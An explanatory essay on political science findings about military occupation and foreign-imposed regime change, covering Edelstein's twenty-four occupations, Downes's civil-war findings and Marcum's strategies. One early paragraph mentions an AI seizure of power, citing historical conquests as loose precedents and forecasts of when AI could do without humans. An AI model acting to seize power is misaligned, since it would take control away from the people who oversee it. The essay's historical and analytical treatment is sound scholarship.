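# Military occupation and foreign-imposed regime change: what political science has found

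## What counts as occupation, annexation and imposed regime change

In a military occupation, a state controls foreign territory but intends to leave. In foreign-imposed regime change, one state removes another state's ruler and then installs or accepts a successor. Governments have done both many times in the past two centuries, sometimes in a single campaign, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. Political scientists compare these cases to learn how often the intervening government got what it wanted, how long it took, and how often civil war or renewed resistance followed.

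Alexander Downes (2011), in *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, counted roughly a hundred imposed regime changes since the defeat of Napoleon in 1815 and attributed more than twenty of them to the United States. Small states have imposed them too. Of the eight Honduran leaders overthrown by outsiders, seven were removed by neighbouring Guatemala, El Salvador or Nicaragua. Systematic study of the subject began much later. When David Edelstein (2004), in *Occupational Hazards*, asked why some occupations succeed and others fail, the American occupation of Iraq was a year old and almost no academic work addressed the question.

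People who study AI have also drawn on this history. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, treated the conquistadors' victories as suggestive precedents for a seizure of power by AI, but warned that they prove nothing about it. An AI system that seized power would still depend on people's work and obedience until AI systems could survive and multiply with no humans left, which Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls self-sufficiency. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of when this dependence will end differ by decades.

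### Occupation and what it is not

Edelstein defines occupation as temporary control of a territory by another state that claims no permanent sovereignty over it. The occupier must intend from the start to leave and hand power to a local government, though it need not set a date. An occupation can cover less than a whole country, as when the Allies occupied Istanbul after the First World War.

Edelstein's definition of occupation depends on whether the occupier intends to leave, and not everyone agrees that it should. The international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti, whom Edelstein cites, asks only whether a power has effective control of territory to which it holds no title, without the consent of the territory's sovereign. Germany's control of France during the Second World War meets Benvenisti's definition but not Edelstein's, because Germany meant to keep control. Edelstein therefore leaves out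 that case, along with Japan's wartime rule over much of Southeast Asia. As a result, Edelstein's numbers cover only occupiers who intended to leave, and they omit some of the most brutal foreign rule of the last century.

Annexation is the permanent absorption of territory into the conqueror's state. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 led to both an annexation and an occupation. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine. It also kept troops in other parts of France as security for an indemnity of 5 billion francs, and withdrew the last of them in September 1873, after France had paid in full.

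Colonial rule is harder to tell apart from occupation. A colonial power may leave, and may say it is preparing the colony for independence, but it is willing to stay indefinitely. France ruled Syria and Lebanon after the First World War under League of Nations mandates. It did not take the mandates' pledge of independence seriously, so Edelstein does not count the two as occupations. He does count the Philippines, which the United States took from Spain in 1898. American leaders argued fiercely over annexing the islands, fought a Filipino insurgency, and then grew reluctant to stay. Edelstein concedes that some would call this colonialism, and they would have a case, since the Philippines became independent only in 1946.

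A brief intervention differs from an occupation in how much the intervening state governs. In December 1989 American forces invaded Panama to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega. *Regime change in Venezuela* (Pires Alves 2026) recounts that Guillermo Endara was sworn in as president on an American base while bombs were still falling on the capital. Edelstein classifies the case as an intervention because the United States took little political control of the country afterwards.

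### Imposed regime change and its three types

Panama was, however, a clear case of imposed regime change. Downes and Jonathan Monten define the term as "the forcible or coerced removal of the effective leader of one state" by the government of another, after which the target state remains formally sovereign. Mark Peceny (2014) quotes this definition in *Article Review 26*, a review of their work, and regards its clarity as both the strength and the weakness of their data.

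In this definition, the "effective" leader is whoever actually holds power, whatever their title. "Coerced" includes rulers who left under threat, before any shot was fired. The sovereignty condition excludes annexations in principle, but the line can be blurred. Downes and O'Rourke (2025), in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, cite Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as regime change by threat because Stalin forced out their leaders in 1940 by threatening to invade. Yet the Soviet Union annexed all three within weeks.

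Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, the most extensive study of these cases, sorts them into three types, which James Lee Ray sets out in a short review of the book:

- *Leadership regime change* replaces the ruler and nothing else. During the War of the Pacific (1879–1884) Chile went through three Peruvian presidents in search of one who would sign a favourable peace.
- *Institutional regime change* replaces the ruler and builds new political institutions as well. The remaking of West Germany and Japan after 1945 is the standard example.
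- *Restoration regime change* brings back a ruler or regime that a coup, a revolution or another foreign power had ousted. In 1994 the United States returned Jean-Bertrand Aristide to the presidency of Haiti. About a fifth of all cases are restorations.

Commentators and politicians often say "regime change" when they mean the fall of a leader, while many foreign policy analysts reserve the term for a change in a country's institutions. The difference became a matter of dispute after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 and flew him to New York. His deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over. Latham (2026), in *Why whatever’s happening in Venezuela isn’t ‘regime change’*, argued that the term means transforming how a country is governed, and that replacing a president with a vice-president falls short of that. Two months later, Pires Alves found the Maduro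 regime still in place without Maduro. The case nevertheless looks like a leadership regime change by Downes's definition, because a foreign government removed the effective leader by force and formally recognized the successor in March. Neither usage is wrong, but readers need Downes's definition to interpret his statistics.

### Where the two categories overlap

Japan after 1945 was both an occupation and an imposed regime change. The United States sent an initial force of 450,000 troops, stayed almost seven years, and rebuilt the political system, though it kept the emperor as a symbolic figure. Edelstein calls this a comprehensive occupation, one that aims to create a particular political system and a productive economy.

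The 1953 coup in Iran was regime change without occupation, because no American army governed the country. The CIA helped depose the prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, and power passed to the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who kept it through repression and with American help.

Allied troops entered the Rhineland, in western Germany, in 1918, and the Allies wanted to prevent the return of a powerful Germany. France at first favoured independence for the region, but none of the occupiers ultimately hoped to install a particular government there. In Edelstein's terms this was a security occupation, one that leaves the political and economic system alone.

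Findings about occupations do not necessarily apply to imposed regime changes, or vice versa. For example, Downes's evidence includes covert coups, but Edelstein's does not.

### How researchers build a list of cases

Edelstein looked for occupations in the aftermath of every war since 1815 in the Correlates of War, a widely used data set, and then searched the historical record for occupations that had not followed a war. Edelstein distinguished occupations from annexations and colonies by what the occupying government had planned at the outset, and from brief interventions by how long the foreigners stayed and how much control they took. The study excludes occupations by the United Nations, which local people often welcome, and those that merely held territory until somebody paid a debt or settled the territory's status. It also excludes Soviet control of Eastern Europe after 1945, partly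 because it would be hard to say when such an occupation ended before 1989.

That left twenty-four completed occupations, plus four still under way in 2004. Edelstein labelled each completed occupation a success, a failure or a mixture by weighing what the occupier achieved over the long term against the resources it used, measured roughly by the length of the occupation and the number of troops. Another historian could reasonably label some of them differently, but Edelstein argues that changing a few marginal labels would not alter the conclusions much.

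Lists of imposed regime changes depend just as heavily on the criteria for inclusion. Monten and Downes counted 107 cases, from Austria's removal of revolutionaries in the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies in 1821 to the fall of Saddam Hussein in 2003. Downes's later book lists 120 between 1816 and 2008. The political scientist Melissa Willard-Foster analysed 133, from covert operations to major invasions.

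Peceny is more concerned about the cases the rule excludes than about the totals. In El Salvador in the 1980s, the United States pushed an allied government to liberalize and, in Peceny's view, helped make it more democratic. The case is excluded because nobody deposed the incumbent. The Dayton Accords, which ended the Bosnian war, are also excluded. Peceny thinks such omissions bias the results against finding that intervention can change a regime for the better. Failed attempts are missing too, and including them might shift the results in the opposite direction.

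Many attempts at regime change fail. O'Rourke studied 64 covert American attempts during the Cold War, and those that relied on supporting foreign dissidents toppled the target government only about one time in ten. Downes's figures cover only what happened after a ruler fell, so they exclude these failures.

### Base rates, regressions and control variables

The simplest use of a list of cases is to calculate a base rate, the share of past cases in a defined class that had a given outcome. Thirteen of Edelstein's twenty-four occupations failed, a base rate of 54 percent. In Downes's 2011 essay, more than 40 percent of imposed regime changes were followed by a civil war within ten years. A base rate is a sensible starting point for forecasting a new case, provided that the case belongs to the class.

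Simply comparing countries that had a foreign-imposed regime change with those that did not is a poor guide to causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign powers overthrow the governments of 50 countries, 40 poor and 10 rich, and leave alone another 50, 10 poor and 40 rich. Suppose too that civil war breaks out in half of all poor countries and a tenth of all rich ones, whether or not anybody intervenes. War then follows in 21 of the 50 countries with a regime change (20 poor, 1 rich) and in 9 of the 50 without one (5 poor, 4 rich). Intervention has no effect in this example, but it appears to more than double the risk because the interveners picked countries where war was already likely, which statisticians call a selection effect. The difference disappears when poor countries are compared only with poor ones and rich countries only with rich ones.

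A regression makes that kind of comparison for many factors at once. The researcher builds a table with, for example, one row for each country in each year. One column records whether a civil war began, another whether the country had recently undergone a regime change, and others record characteristics such as its wealth and ethnic make-up. The regression estimates how much the chance of war differs between rows with and without a regime change when those other characteristics, called control variables, are equal. In the invented example, wealth is the control variable that matters.

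Adding more controls does not always improve an analysis. Ray criticizes Downes on this point, saying that a good choice of controls leaves out intervening variables, the steps by which a cause produces its effect. If a regime change breaks up the army and the disbanded soldiers start a war, a researcher who holds the state of the army constant will hide part of the regime change's effect on war.

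Researchers can also use matching, which discards most of the data and compares each case only with countries that closely resembled it. This can change the result. Across all 6,618 observations in Monten and Downes's data, foreign efforts to build democratic institutions had a strong positive link with later democracy. After matching, the link was too weak to be conclusive, and Peceny accepts that the matched result deserves more weight.

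These statistical methods don't work well with very few cases. Edelstein compared his twenty-four occupations directly, without even a basic significance test, because dividing them by type and outcome leaves too few in each group.

### Five explanations

Scholars who agree on much of the history still disagree about its causes. Edelstein argues that an occupation has time to succeed mainly when occupier and occupied fear the same outside enemy. Downes argues that imposed regime change itself leads to civil war and insecure rulers, because it can scatter an armed and resentful military and because the new leader cannot please both a foreign patron and the people at home. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) expect imposed democracy to last only where the target country is already fairly rich, socially homogeneous and used to representative government. Other scholars argue that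 people will accept alien rule, meaning government by those they regard as outsiders, if it is fair and provides what they need. The bleakest explanation is that a conqueror can profit from a population that hates it if it uses enough coercion and finds enough collaborators (local people who work for or inform the occupier, whatever their motive).

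## The view that occupation succeeds only under a shared outside threat

Edelstein argues that most occupations fail because both the occupier and the occupied population are impatient for them to end. An occupier needs years to rebuild a government, or even to make sure the next one won't be hostile. During those years nationalist resentment grows, and a small minority willing to fight can make the occupation too expensive to continue. The occupier's own public also gets tired of paying for it.

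Staying longer is not enough. American troops spent nineteen years in Haiti and eight in the Dominican Republic, and both occupations failed. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, had concluded that nation-building normally takes at least five years. Edelstein objects that RAND never asked why some occupiers are willing to stay that long, or why some populations let them. His answer is that three conditions buy time:

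- *The population needs help.* A ruinous war discredits the regime that lost it, and people who cannot rebuild alone will put up with foreigners who can help.
- *Occupier and occupied fear the same outside enemy.* People then accept soldiers who protect them, and the occupier has a reason to keep paying. A threat from inside the country usually has the opposite effect, because rival local groups disagree about who the enemy is, and some of them conclude that it is the occupier.
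- *The occupier's promise to leave is believable.* People must also expect that the government it leaves behind will be independent.

In a 2008 book, also called *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein made the threat central. He argues that an occupied people judge whether the occupier or another power is more likely to deny them self-rule, based on each power's strength, ideology and record of giving countries back. Wartime destruction still matters in this version, but mainly because it leaves a country more vulnerable to its neighbours.

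### Judging success against cost

Edelstein weighs an occupation's long-term achievements against its costs from the occupier's point of view. He counts the Soviet occupation of North Korea as a success because the North stayed in the communist bloc throughout the Cold War.

Edelstein weighs what an occupation achieved against the money, troops and lives it took, the opportunities it missed and the enemies it made. Occupiers rarely leave before they can claim to have achieved something, so most occupations would look fairly good on achievements alone. In the Philippines, the United States gained a military foothold in Asia, and Filipinos eventually got democratic elections. Edelstein still calls the occupation a failure because it lasted until 1945, involved a major war against insurgents and antagonized Japan.

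Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and did not fully leave for seventy-two years. The historian Niall Ferguson considers the occupation a success, since Britain kept safe passage through the Suez Canal and, in his view, improved Egyptians' lives. Edelstein calls it a failure, arguing that Britain might have kept its access to the canal anyway and that the occupation was far longer and costlier than any British leader had expected.

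Some of Edelstein's other verdicts are debatable too. The United States occupied Japan's Ryukyu Islands, which include Okinawa, for twenty-seven years. He describes that occupation as lengthy and costly, much like the one in the Philippines, but scores it as a success. Austria became neutral in 1955, so neither the Western powers nor the Soviet Union gained it as an ally. He scores the Western occupation as a success and the Soviet one as a failure, which is defensible because Austria also became a liberal democracy with an open economy.

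### The twenty-four cases

By these standards, seven occupations succeeded (29 percent), four had mixed results (17 percent) and thirteen failed (54 percent). One of the failures, Israel's occupation of the West Bank and Gaza, was still going on when Edelstein wrote. The table gives his 2004 judgements. "External" means an outside threat that he thinks both occupier and occupied recognized.

| Territory (main occupiers) | Years | Help needed | Threat | Credibility of promise to leave | Outcome |
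|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (Britain, Russia, Prussia, Austria) | 1815–18 | Yes | None | High | Success |
| Italy (Britain, US) | 1943–47 | Yes | External | High | Success |
| West Austria (Britain, US, France) | 1945–55 | Yes | External | High | Success |
| West Germany (France, Britain, US) | 1945–52 | Yes | External | High | Success |
| Japan (US) | 1945–52 | Yes | External | Medium | Success |
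| Ryukyu Islands (US) | 1945–72 | Partly | External | Medium | Success |
| North Korea (Soviet Union) | 1945–48 | No | External | Medium | Success |
| Ili, in China (Russia) | 1871–81 | Partly | None | Low | Mixed |
| Palestine (Britain) | 1919–47 | Partly | Internal | Medium | Mixed |
| Saar (France) | 1920–35 | Partly | None | High | Mixed |
| South Korea (US) | 1945–48 | No | External | Low | Mixed |
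| Egypt (Britain) | 1882–1954 | No | None | Low | Failure |
| Cuba (US) | 1898–1902 | No | None | Low | Failure |
| Philippines (US) | 1898–1945 | No | Internal | Low | Failure |
| Cuba (US) | 1906–09 | No | Internal | Low | Failure |
| Haiti (US) | 1915–34 | No | None | Low | Failure |
| Dominican Republic (US) | 1916–24 | No | None | Low | Failure |
| Istanbul (France, Britain, Italy) | 1918–23 | No | None | Medium | Failure |
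| Germany (France, Britain, US) | 1918–30 | Yes | None | High | Failure |
| Iraq (Britain) | 1918–32 | No | Internal | Medium | Failure |
| East Austria (Soviet Union) | 1945–55 | Yes | None | Low | Failure |
| West Bank and Gaza (Israel) | 1967– | No | None | Low | Failure |
| Cambodia (Vietnam) | 1979–89 | No | Internal | Low | Failure |
| Southern Lebanon (Israel) | 1982–2000 | No | Internal | Low | Failure |

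Threat is the factor most closely linked to an occupation's outcome. Six of the seven occupations with a shared external threat succeeded, and the seventh, South Korea, had mixed results. Of the eleven occupations with no threat, one succeeded and eight failed. Five of the six with an internal threat failed.

The other two conditions are also associated with success, though less closely. Occupations succeeded in five of the seven cases where people needed help and failed in eleven of the thirteen where they did not. Four of the six occupiers with a highly credible promise to leave succeeded, but none of the twelve whose promise lacked credibility did.

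The occupations of France after Napoleon and Germany after the First World War have the same entries for all three conditions, but the first succeeded and the second failed. Edelstein explains in the book that the allies in France restored the old monarchy quickly, attempted little else, and finished before either side lost patience. That is plausible, but it is an extra explanation for one case.

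More ambitious occupations also seem to do better in the table. Nine of the seventeen comprehensive occupations, the more ambitious kind, had full or mixed success, compared with two of the seven security occupations. Edelstein suggests, cautiously, that occupiers may do better when they attempt more. However, all seven occupations with a shared external threat were comprehensive. None of the other ten comprehensive occupations fully succeeded, while one of the seven security occupations did, so the shared threat may explain the apparent advantage of ambition. The occupations with a shared threat also all began in the 1940s, which makes the effect of the threat hard to separate from everything else that was unusual about those years.

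In the book, Edelstein revises his count to twenty-six finished cases. All five with a shared external threat succeeded. Of the fifteen with no external threat, ten failed and two succeeded. Of the six with an internal threat, four failed and two had mixed results. The record for external threats is now perfect partly because he reclassified North Korea as a success without one, attributing it instead to an effective Soviet strategy of coercion. It is difficult to establish what a whole population feared in 1945, and with so few cases, reclassifying one makes a real difference to the results.

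Edelstein's 2004 list has fourteen occupations that began in 1945 or later, including the four still under way, but other researchers' lists are much longer. *Concluding Conquest* (2017) finds forty-two since the end of the Second World War, including Indonesia's rule over East Timor, which Indonesia had annexed. According to a Columbia University profile, the political scientist Simon Collard-Wexler counts more than 160 since the early twentieth century.

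### Promising to leave

Occupiers can easily promise to leave, but they have trouble convincing people that they will. By one count, British governments said nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907 that they intended to withdraw from Egypt.

Edelstein thinks fixed deadlines for withdrawal usually fail. An occupier in firm control loses little by breaking its own deadline, and if people do believe the date, armed groups can wait for it. The Dayton agreement of 1995 gave the NATO-led force in Bosnia twelve months. The analyst Jane Sharp, whom Edelstein cites, reported that this schedule encouraged the former enemies to prepare for the next battle.

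Edelstein prefers *contingent withdrawal*, in which the occupier hands over power in stages, without a fixed end date, for as long as the population cooperates. The Allies did this in Italy from 1943, returning southern districts to Italian administration as the front moved north, on condition that Italians helped to purge fascists and did not resist Allied troops. Italians further north could see what cooperation would bring. In Germany the Western Allies allowed a federal government in 1949, three years before the occupation ended, but kept considerable control over its military and foreign policy. The method's weakness is that each side has to trust the other's word soon after a war.

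Sharing the occupation with other countries can also make the promise more believable, because a coalition is unlikely to want a joint empire. The French leader Georges Clemenceau insisted on Allied participation in the Rhineland occupation partly for this reason. But the partners disagreed. France wanted to keep Germany weak, Britain worried about French as well as German ambitions, and the United States mainly wanted to go home. The last troops left in 1930, before the agreed fifteen years were up. Of nine occupations that involved several powers or had an international body's approval, four succeeded, two had mixed results and three failed.

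Many people defend multilateral occupation as more legitimate. Edelstein doubts that this matters much. He thinks people will come to see an occupation as legitimate if it makes them safer and better off, and that international approval will not save one that leaves them insecure. He also finds that governing through local officials did not consistently affect credibility.

Even a sincere promise to leave can backfire. In 1898 the US Congress renounced any claim to sovereignty over Cuba, and American troops left in 1902. But under the Platt Amendment, Cuba had to accept that the United States would intervene again if disorder broke out. This gave the Liberals a reason to cause disorder when they lost the 1905 elections, and American troops returned in 1906. Edelstein thinks that an occupier has already failed if it must choose between staying too long, as Britain did in Egypt, and leaving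 too soon, as the United States did in Cuba.

### Japan and Haiti

In 1945 Japan was in ruins and needed help, but it had industrial resources to recover with. It paid twice as much towards the occupation as it received in American aid. The United States kept the emperor and introduced a new constitution early, which suggested that the Japanese would govern themselves again.

Japan also felt threatened by a neighbour, the Soviet Union. Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru, a conservative, was sceptical of the Americans' democratic reforms but grateful for their protection. He wrote in his memoirs that Hokkaido, Japan's northern island, would have become another East Germany or North Korea if Soviet forces had entered it. Some historical evidence suggests that Stalin had already conceded Japan to the United States, so Yoshida may have been wrong about the danger, but Edelstein's theory requires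 only that he believed in it.

The United States occupied Haiti in 1915 with about 2,000 troops. It wanted to keep Germany away from the approaches to the Panama Canal, protect American bondholders and create stable institutions. Germany's defeat in 1918 removed the outside threat, but the Americans stayed for another sixteen years, partly to protect their investments.

Haitians had not wanted the occupation and had little reason to expect real self-government from it. Smedley Butler, an American Marine officer, described one election in which the occupiers found 400 people who would vote for their candidate. They announced the polls five minutes before opening them and closed them about two hours later, once the 400 had voted. The United States withdrew in 1934, when conditions were getting worse and no foreign danger justified staying.

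The contrast fits the theory, but Japan and Haiti differed in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Japan was richer, had just lost a total war, and was initially occupied by more than two hundred times as many soldiers.

West Germany offers a better comparison, because the threat varied within a single occupation. John McCloy, who headed the American administration there from 1949 to 1952, recalled that "we could do no wrong" in Berlin, where the Soviet threat was closest, while people elsewhere in the American zone were more likely to criticize. This is one official's memory, but it describes the kind of difference that a shared threat should produce.

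The timing in Japan fits this view less well. According to the historian John Dower, whom Edelstein cites, Japanese leftists and liberals commonly saw the Americans as liberators until 1947. Then, as the Cold War took hold, the United States abandoned much of its programme to democratize and demilitarize Japan and began to purge communists, and many Japanese became disillusioned. Fear of the Soviet Union therefore cannot be the main reason for the early calm. It better explains why the Americans, who had expected to stay two or three years, were willing to stay almost seven.

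Force may account for some of that calm, and devastation for more of it. Willard-Foster (2009), in *Planning the Peace and Enforcing the Surrender*, argues that people who treat Germany and Japan as models often overlook the first phase, when the United States was prepared to use coercion to deter resistance. Barnes, who studied the occupation of Japan, thinks the same approach can work only after a total war, in a completely devastated country that accepts its own occupation, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Architects of Occupation*.

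### Iraq, Afghanistan, Bosnia and Kosovo

In 2004 Edelstein forecast that the occupation of Iraq was heading for failure. Many Iraqis had never thought it necessary, the worst threats came from groups inside the country, and Iraqis doubted that the United States would allow a truly independent government. He still thought the United States might do better to stay, because leaving early risked civil war or a hostile regime.

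Sectarian civil war broke out in Iraq while American troops were still there. The United States withdrew in December 2011. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities, and American forces returned, much as they had returned to Cuba in 1906.

For Afghanistan, Edelstein recorded an internal threat, a population only partly in need of help, and a moderately credible promise to leave. He recorded no outcome. The United States and its allies stayed for almost twenty years. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban, the Islamist movement it had overthrown in 2001, to withdraw within fourteen months, the kind of deadline Edelstein had warned about. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August 2021, and the last American troops left two weeks later.

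Edelstein's theory predicts both outcomes, but they are a weak test of it. More than half of the earlier occupations had failed, so someone who knew only the base rate would also have expected failure.

Bosnia and Kosovo fit the theory less well. Edelstein expected occupations to fail more often in places that faced both internal and external threats, as he thought these two did. Neither has returned to full-scale war. The European Union took over the Bosnian mission from NATO in 2004, and Kosovo declared independence in 2008. Foreign troops were still in both countries two decades after the fighting, which counts against the occupations, but "mixed" seems a fairer label than "failure". Kosovo is also a doubtful test because the United Nations administered it from 1999, and Edelstein's study excludes UN occupations.

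### Did policy matter more than the threat?

The political scientist Jack Snyder endorsed Edelstein's book and wished it had been available before the invasion of Iraq. Marcum (2015) is less convinced. In *To Dictate the Peace*, Marcum studies 137 occupations that followed wars between states from 1815 to 2003, and argues that success depends largely on how the occupier handles local leaders. These leaders have good reasons to refuse the occupier's demands, since they can lose their position at home if they comply.

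Marcum distinguishes three strategies. An occupier can *dominate* local leaders, leaving them few decisions, or *accommodate* them by giving them authority and concessions. It can also *dictate*, by setting a demand, leaving them to carry it out, and rewarding or punishing them depending on whether they do. The allies dictated in France in 1816. The Duke of Richelieu, who led the French government, asked them to reduce the occupying army, which France was paying for. They refused as long as the uncooperative Chamber, the elected house of parliament, remained in office, and Richelieu gave in and dissolved it.

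In Marcum's regression, an occupier that dictated had a 61 percent chance of success, compared with 28 percent for one that dominated. An international threat had no statistically significant effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. The predicted chance of success fell slightly with the length of the occupation, from 44 percent after about two years to 40 percent after about eight.

Marcum suggests that an outside power can give local leaders a reason to hold out. When Chile occupied Lima in 1881, it let Peruvian notables choose a president, Francisco García Calderón, who was supposed to sign away territory. He stalled, probably because he expected American support. The Chileans arrested him and eventually found a successor, Miguel Iglesias, who would sign.

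Marcum tests something different from Edelstein's theory, so these results do not refute it. The theory depends on a fear that the occupier and the population share, but Marcum's regression measures whether a rival state threatened the occupier's interests in the territory, because it is hard to find out what the population feared. Marcum's list also includes wartime conquests and occupations meant to seize territory, which Edelstein leaves out. Marcum ignores cost when judging success and makes that judgment at the moment an occupation ends, so the American return to Cuba in 1906 does not count against the occupation that ended in 1902.

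The two theories overlap in practice because contingent withdrawal is close to dictating. In both, the occupier relaxes its control in return for cooperation. The two accounts of North Korea nearly agree. Marcum recounts that the popular nationalist Cho Man-sik rejected a plan for international trusteeship and was arrested, while Kim Il Sung accepted the plan and became leader. Edelstein's book also credits Soviet coercion. The accounts differ more on Japan, where Marcum argues that the Americans compelled reluctant politicians to accept burdensome terms on the constitution, the economy and rearmament.

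Edelstein thinks that policy matters too. During the Second World War, the United States trained future administrators in the languages, history and culture of Germany and Japan, at universities including Yale and Virginia. Its first military governor in Cuba, by contrast, had received no clear instructions about the purpose of the occupation. But he thinks good preparation cannot create a common enemy, so governments should choose carefully which countries they occupy, and generally avoid occupation if they can.

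He also concedes that his three conditions are partly effects of success. When an occupation goes well, people become more likely to think the occupation necessary, share the occupier's fears and believe its promises. A researcher looking back at a successful occupation is therefore likely to find a shared threat even if it contributed little to the result. This makes the six successes out of seven weaker evidence than they appear.

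## The view that imposed regime change causes civil war and insecure rulers

Edelstein accepts that an occupation can succeed if occupier and occupied fear the same enemy. Downes is more pessimistic about imposed regime change, arguing in *Catastrophic Success* that overthrowing a foreign ruler is often the easy part, and that the overthrow itself causes much of what goes wrong afterwards, including civil war and the violent removal of the new ruler.

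A review of the book in Responsible Statecraft (2021) describes the two mechanisms behind this argument. Military disintegration is the break-up of a defeated army, whose soldiers then become rebels. The competing principals problem arises when a new ruler answers to both a foreign patron and the people at home, who want opposite things. Either mechanism can cause trouble without the other. An intervener who picks a popular ruler may still face thousands of armed men from the old army, and the country may refuse to obey a ruler even if he was installed without a war.

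### When a defeated army scatters

A defeated army can surrender as a body, hand in its weapons and go home under supervision, or it can fall apart as soldiers walk away with their guns. Soldiers who leave this way have training and comrades they trust, but they have lost their pay and status, and many fear what the new government will do to them. Downes and O'Rourke warn that even a decisive victory on land can go wrong for this reason, as it did in Iraq after 2003.

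Cambodia went through the whole process after Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 to overthrow the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled the country. Well over a million Cambodians had died under Khmer Rouge rule, so the Vietnamese had a better chance of being welcomed than most invaders. They took the capital, Phnom Penh, two weeks later and installed a government under Heng Samrin, a former Khmer Rouge officer who had defected.

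But the Khmer Rouge army never surrendered. Its leader, Pol Pot, escaped, and many of its soldiers retreated to the Thai border, where Thailand let them shelter and China supplied weapons. They rebuilt their forces and fought the Vietnamese for a decade. Vietnam withdrew its army in 1989, before the war ended, and the last Khmer Rouge units did not give up until the end of the 1990s.

The army's escape was probably not enough to cause such a long war. The Khmer Rouge also had a safe base across a border and the support of a great power. They had wrecked the Cambodian state before losing power, abolishing money, emptying the cities and killing officials, so the new government had very little to fight them with.

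Japan's army, by contrast, laid down its arms as a body after the emperor announced the surrender in August 1945. Millions of soldiers complied, and no insurgency followed. This is another reason the American occupation was calm, besides fear of the Soviet Union. Regime change usually makes an orderly surrender harder to get because it removes the leader whose orders the soldiers would have obeyed, but in Japan the Americans kept the emperor on the throne.

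### A ruler caught between patron and public

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates a task to an agent. A ruler whom foreigners have put in power is an agent with two principals, the foreign patron and the public. The patron expects something in return for its effort, such as territory, bases, debt payments or action against its enemies, while the public expects its ruler to put the country first.

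Suppose an imposed ruler can choose policies on a scale from 0, which gives the public everything it wants, to 100, which gives the foreign patron everything it wants. If the public will revolt against any policy above 40 and the patron will turn on the ruler for choosing anything below 60, no policy is safe. If the public would instead accept policies up to 70, the ruler could survive by choosing one between 60 and 70. The danger therefore depends on how far apart the two sides are and whether each can carry out its threat.

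One of Downes's cases is Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the Hutu militiamen responsible fled to camps in eastern Zaire and raided Rwanda from there. In 1996 Rwanda and Uganda invaded alongside Zairean rebels led by Laurent-Désiré Kabila. Zaire's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, fled in May 1997, and Kabila became president. A Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, took command of the Congolese army.

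Rwanda wanted Kabila to crush the militias and to tolerate Rwandan soldiers in the country. Many Congolese resented those soldiers and regarded Kabila as a puppet. In July 1998 he sided with the public against Rwanda, dismissing Kabarebe and ordering the foreign troops out. Within days, army units in the east mutinied, and Rwanda and Uganda invaded again to support a new rebellion. Angola and Zimbabwe sent troops and saved Kabila's government, but one of his bodyguards shot him dead in January 2001.

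Rwanda and Uganda tried to overthrow Kabila just over a year after installing him. They quarreled with him partly over the militias, but they also profited from Congolese minerals. Still, it is hard to see what Kabila could have done differently. Keeping Kabarebe, his Rwandan army chief, would have confirmed his domestic opponents' belief that he served foreigners.

Patrons often choose badly because they listen to exiles. Downes and O'Rourke recount that exiled Mexican conservatives assured Napoleon III of France that their countrymen would welcome an Austrian archduke as ruler. Ahmed Chalabi, an Iraqi exile, made similar promises to the Bush administration before the invasion of Iraq. France and the United States both ended up fighting powerful insurgencies. Exiles who need a foreign army to take power have an obvious reason to exaggerate how easy it will be, and they may well need the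 same army to stay in power.

### How often civil war follows

Civil war followed about a third of the 120 regime changes on Downes's list within ten years. The figure in his 2011 essay was more than 40 percent, so the rate depends on which cases a researcher includes and how they identify a civil war.

Most imposed regime changes did not lead to civil war within a decade. The chance was one in three, or about 4 percent a year if the risk is the same every year. Downes claims that imposed regime changes raise the risk of civil war, and he tests this using regressions, matching, and a comparison of successful regime changes with failed attempts.

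Some of the violence is part of the overthrow and has little to do with either mechanism. In *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, Downes gives the example of Hungary, where a Romanian invasion removed Béla Kun's communist government in 1919. Kun's successor, Miklós Horthy, then conducted a "White Terror" that killed roughly 5,000 supposed communists and their supporters. The winners did this killing, so neither a disciplined surrender by the old army nor a more popular ruler with the same aims would have prevented it.

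According to Ray's review, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), the bad outcomes are particularly likely when the intervener replaces only the leader, even though this is the most modest kind of regime change. They are more likely still if the army also falls apart. One plausible reason is that the new ruler has no new police force, party or parliament to help them stay in power. Restored rulers, by contrast, often still have followers from their earlier time in power.

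Replacing a leader also takes few resources, which tempts governments to try it repeatedly. But the competing principals problem is worst when the patron's main demand is something no popular ruler could grant. In the War of the Pacific, for example, any Peruvian president who signed away territory to Chile, the patron, would have been doing what the Peruvian public most objected to.

### How imposed rulers lose office

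The same reasoning implies that imposed rulers should often fall to coups, revolts and assassinations. Downes calls this irregular removal, as opposed to regular removal by an election, a term limit or another accepted procedure. He compared imposed rulers with other national leaders in two data sets. The first covers 1875 to 2004 and has one row for each leader's whole time in office. The second covers 1919 to 2004 and has one row for each leader in each year.

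A leader can leave office only once, so someone who dies in a coup in the second year cannot lose an election in the fourth. If a researcher looked at elections alone, coup victims would look like leaders whom voters never rejected. Downes therefore used a competing risks analysis, which estimates the chance of each kind of exit among leaders still in office while allowing for the chance that another kind comes first.

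Downes and O'Rourke report that opponents later removed nearly half of all imposed leaders by force, and that imposed leaders were more likely than others to lose power that way. This was true whether the intervener had acted openly or covertly. Carlos Castillo Armas, whom the CIA helped into power in Guatemala in 1954, lasted three years before a guard shot him.

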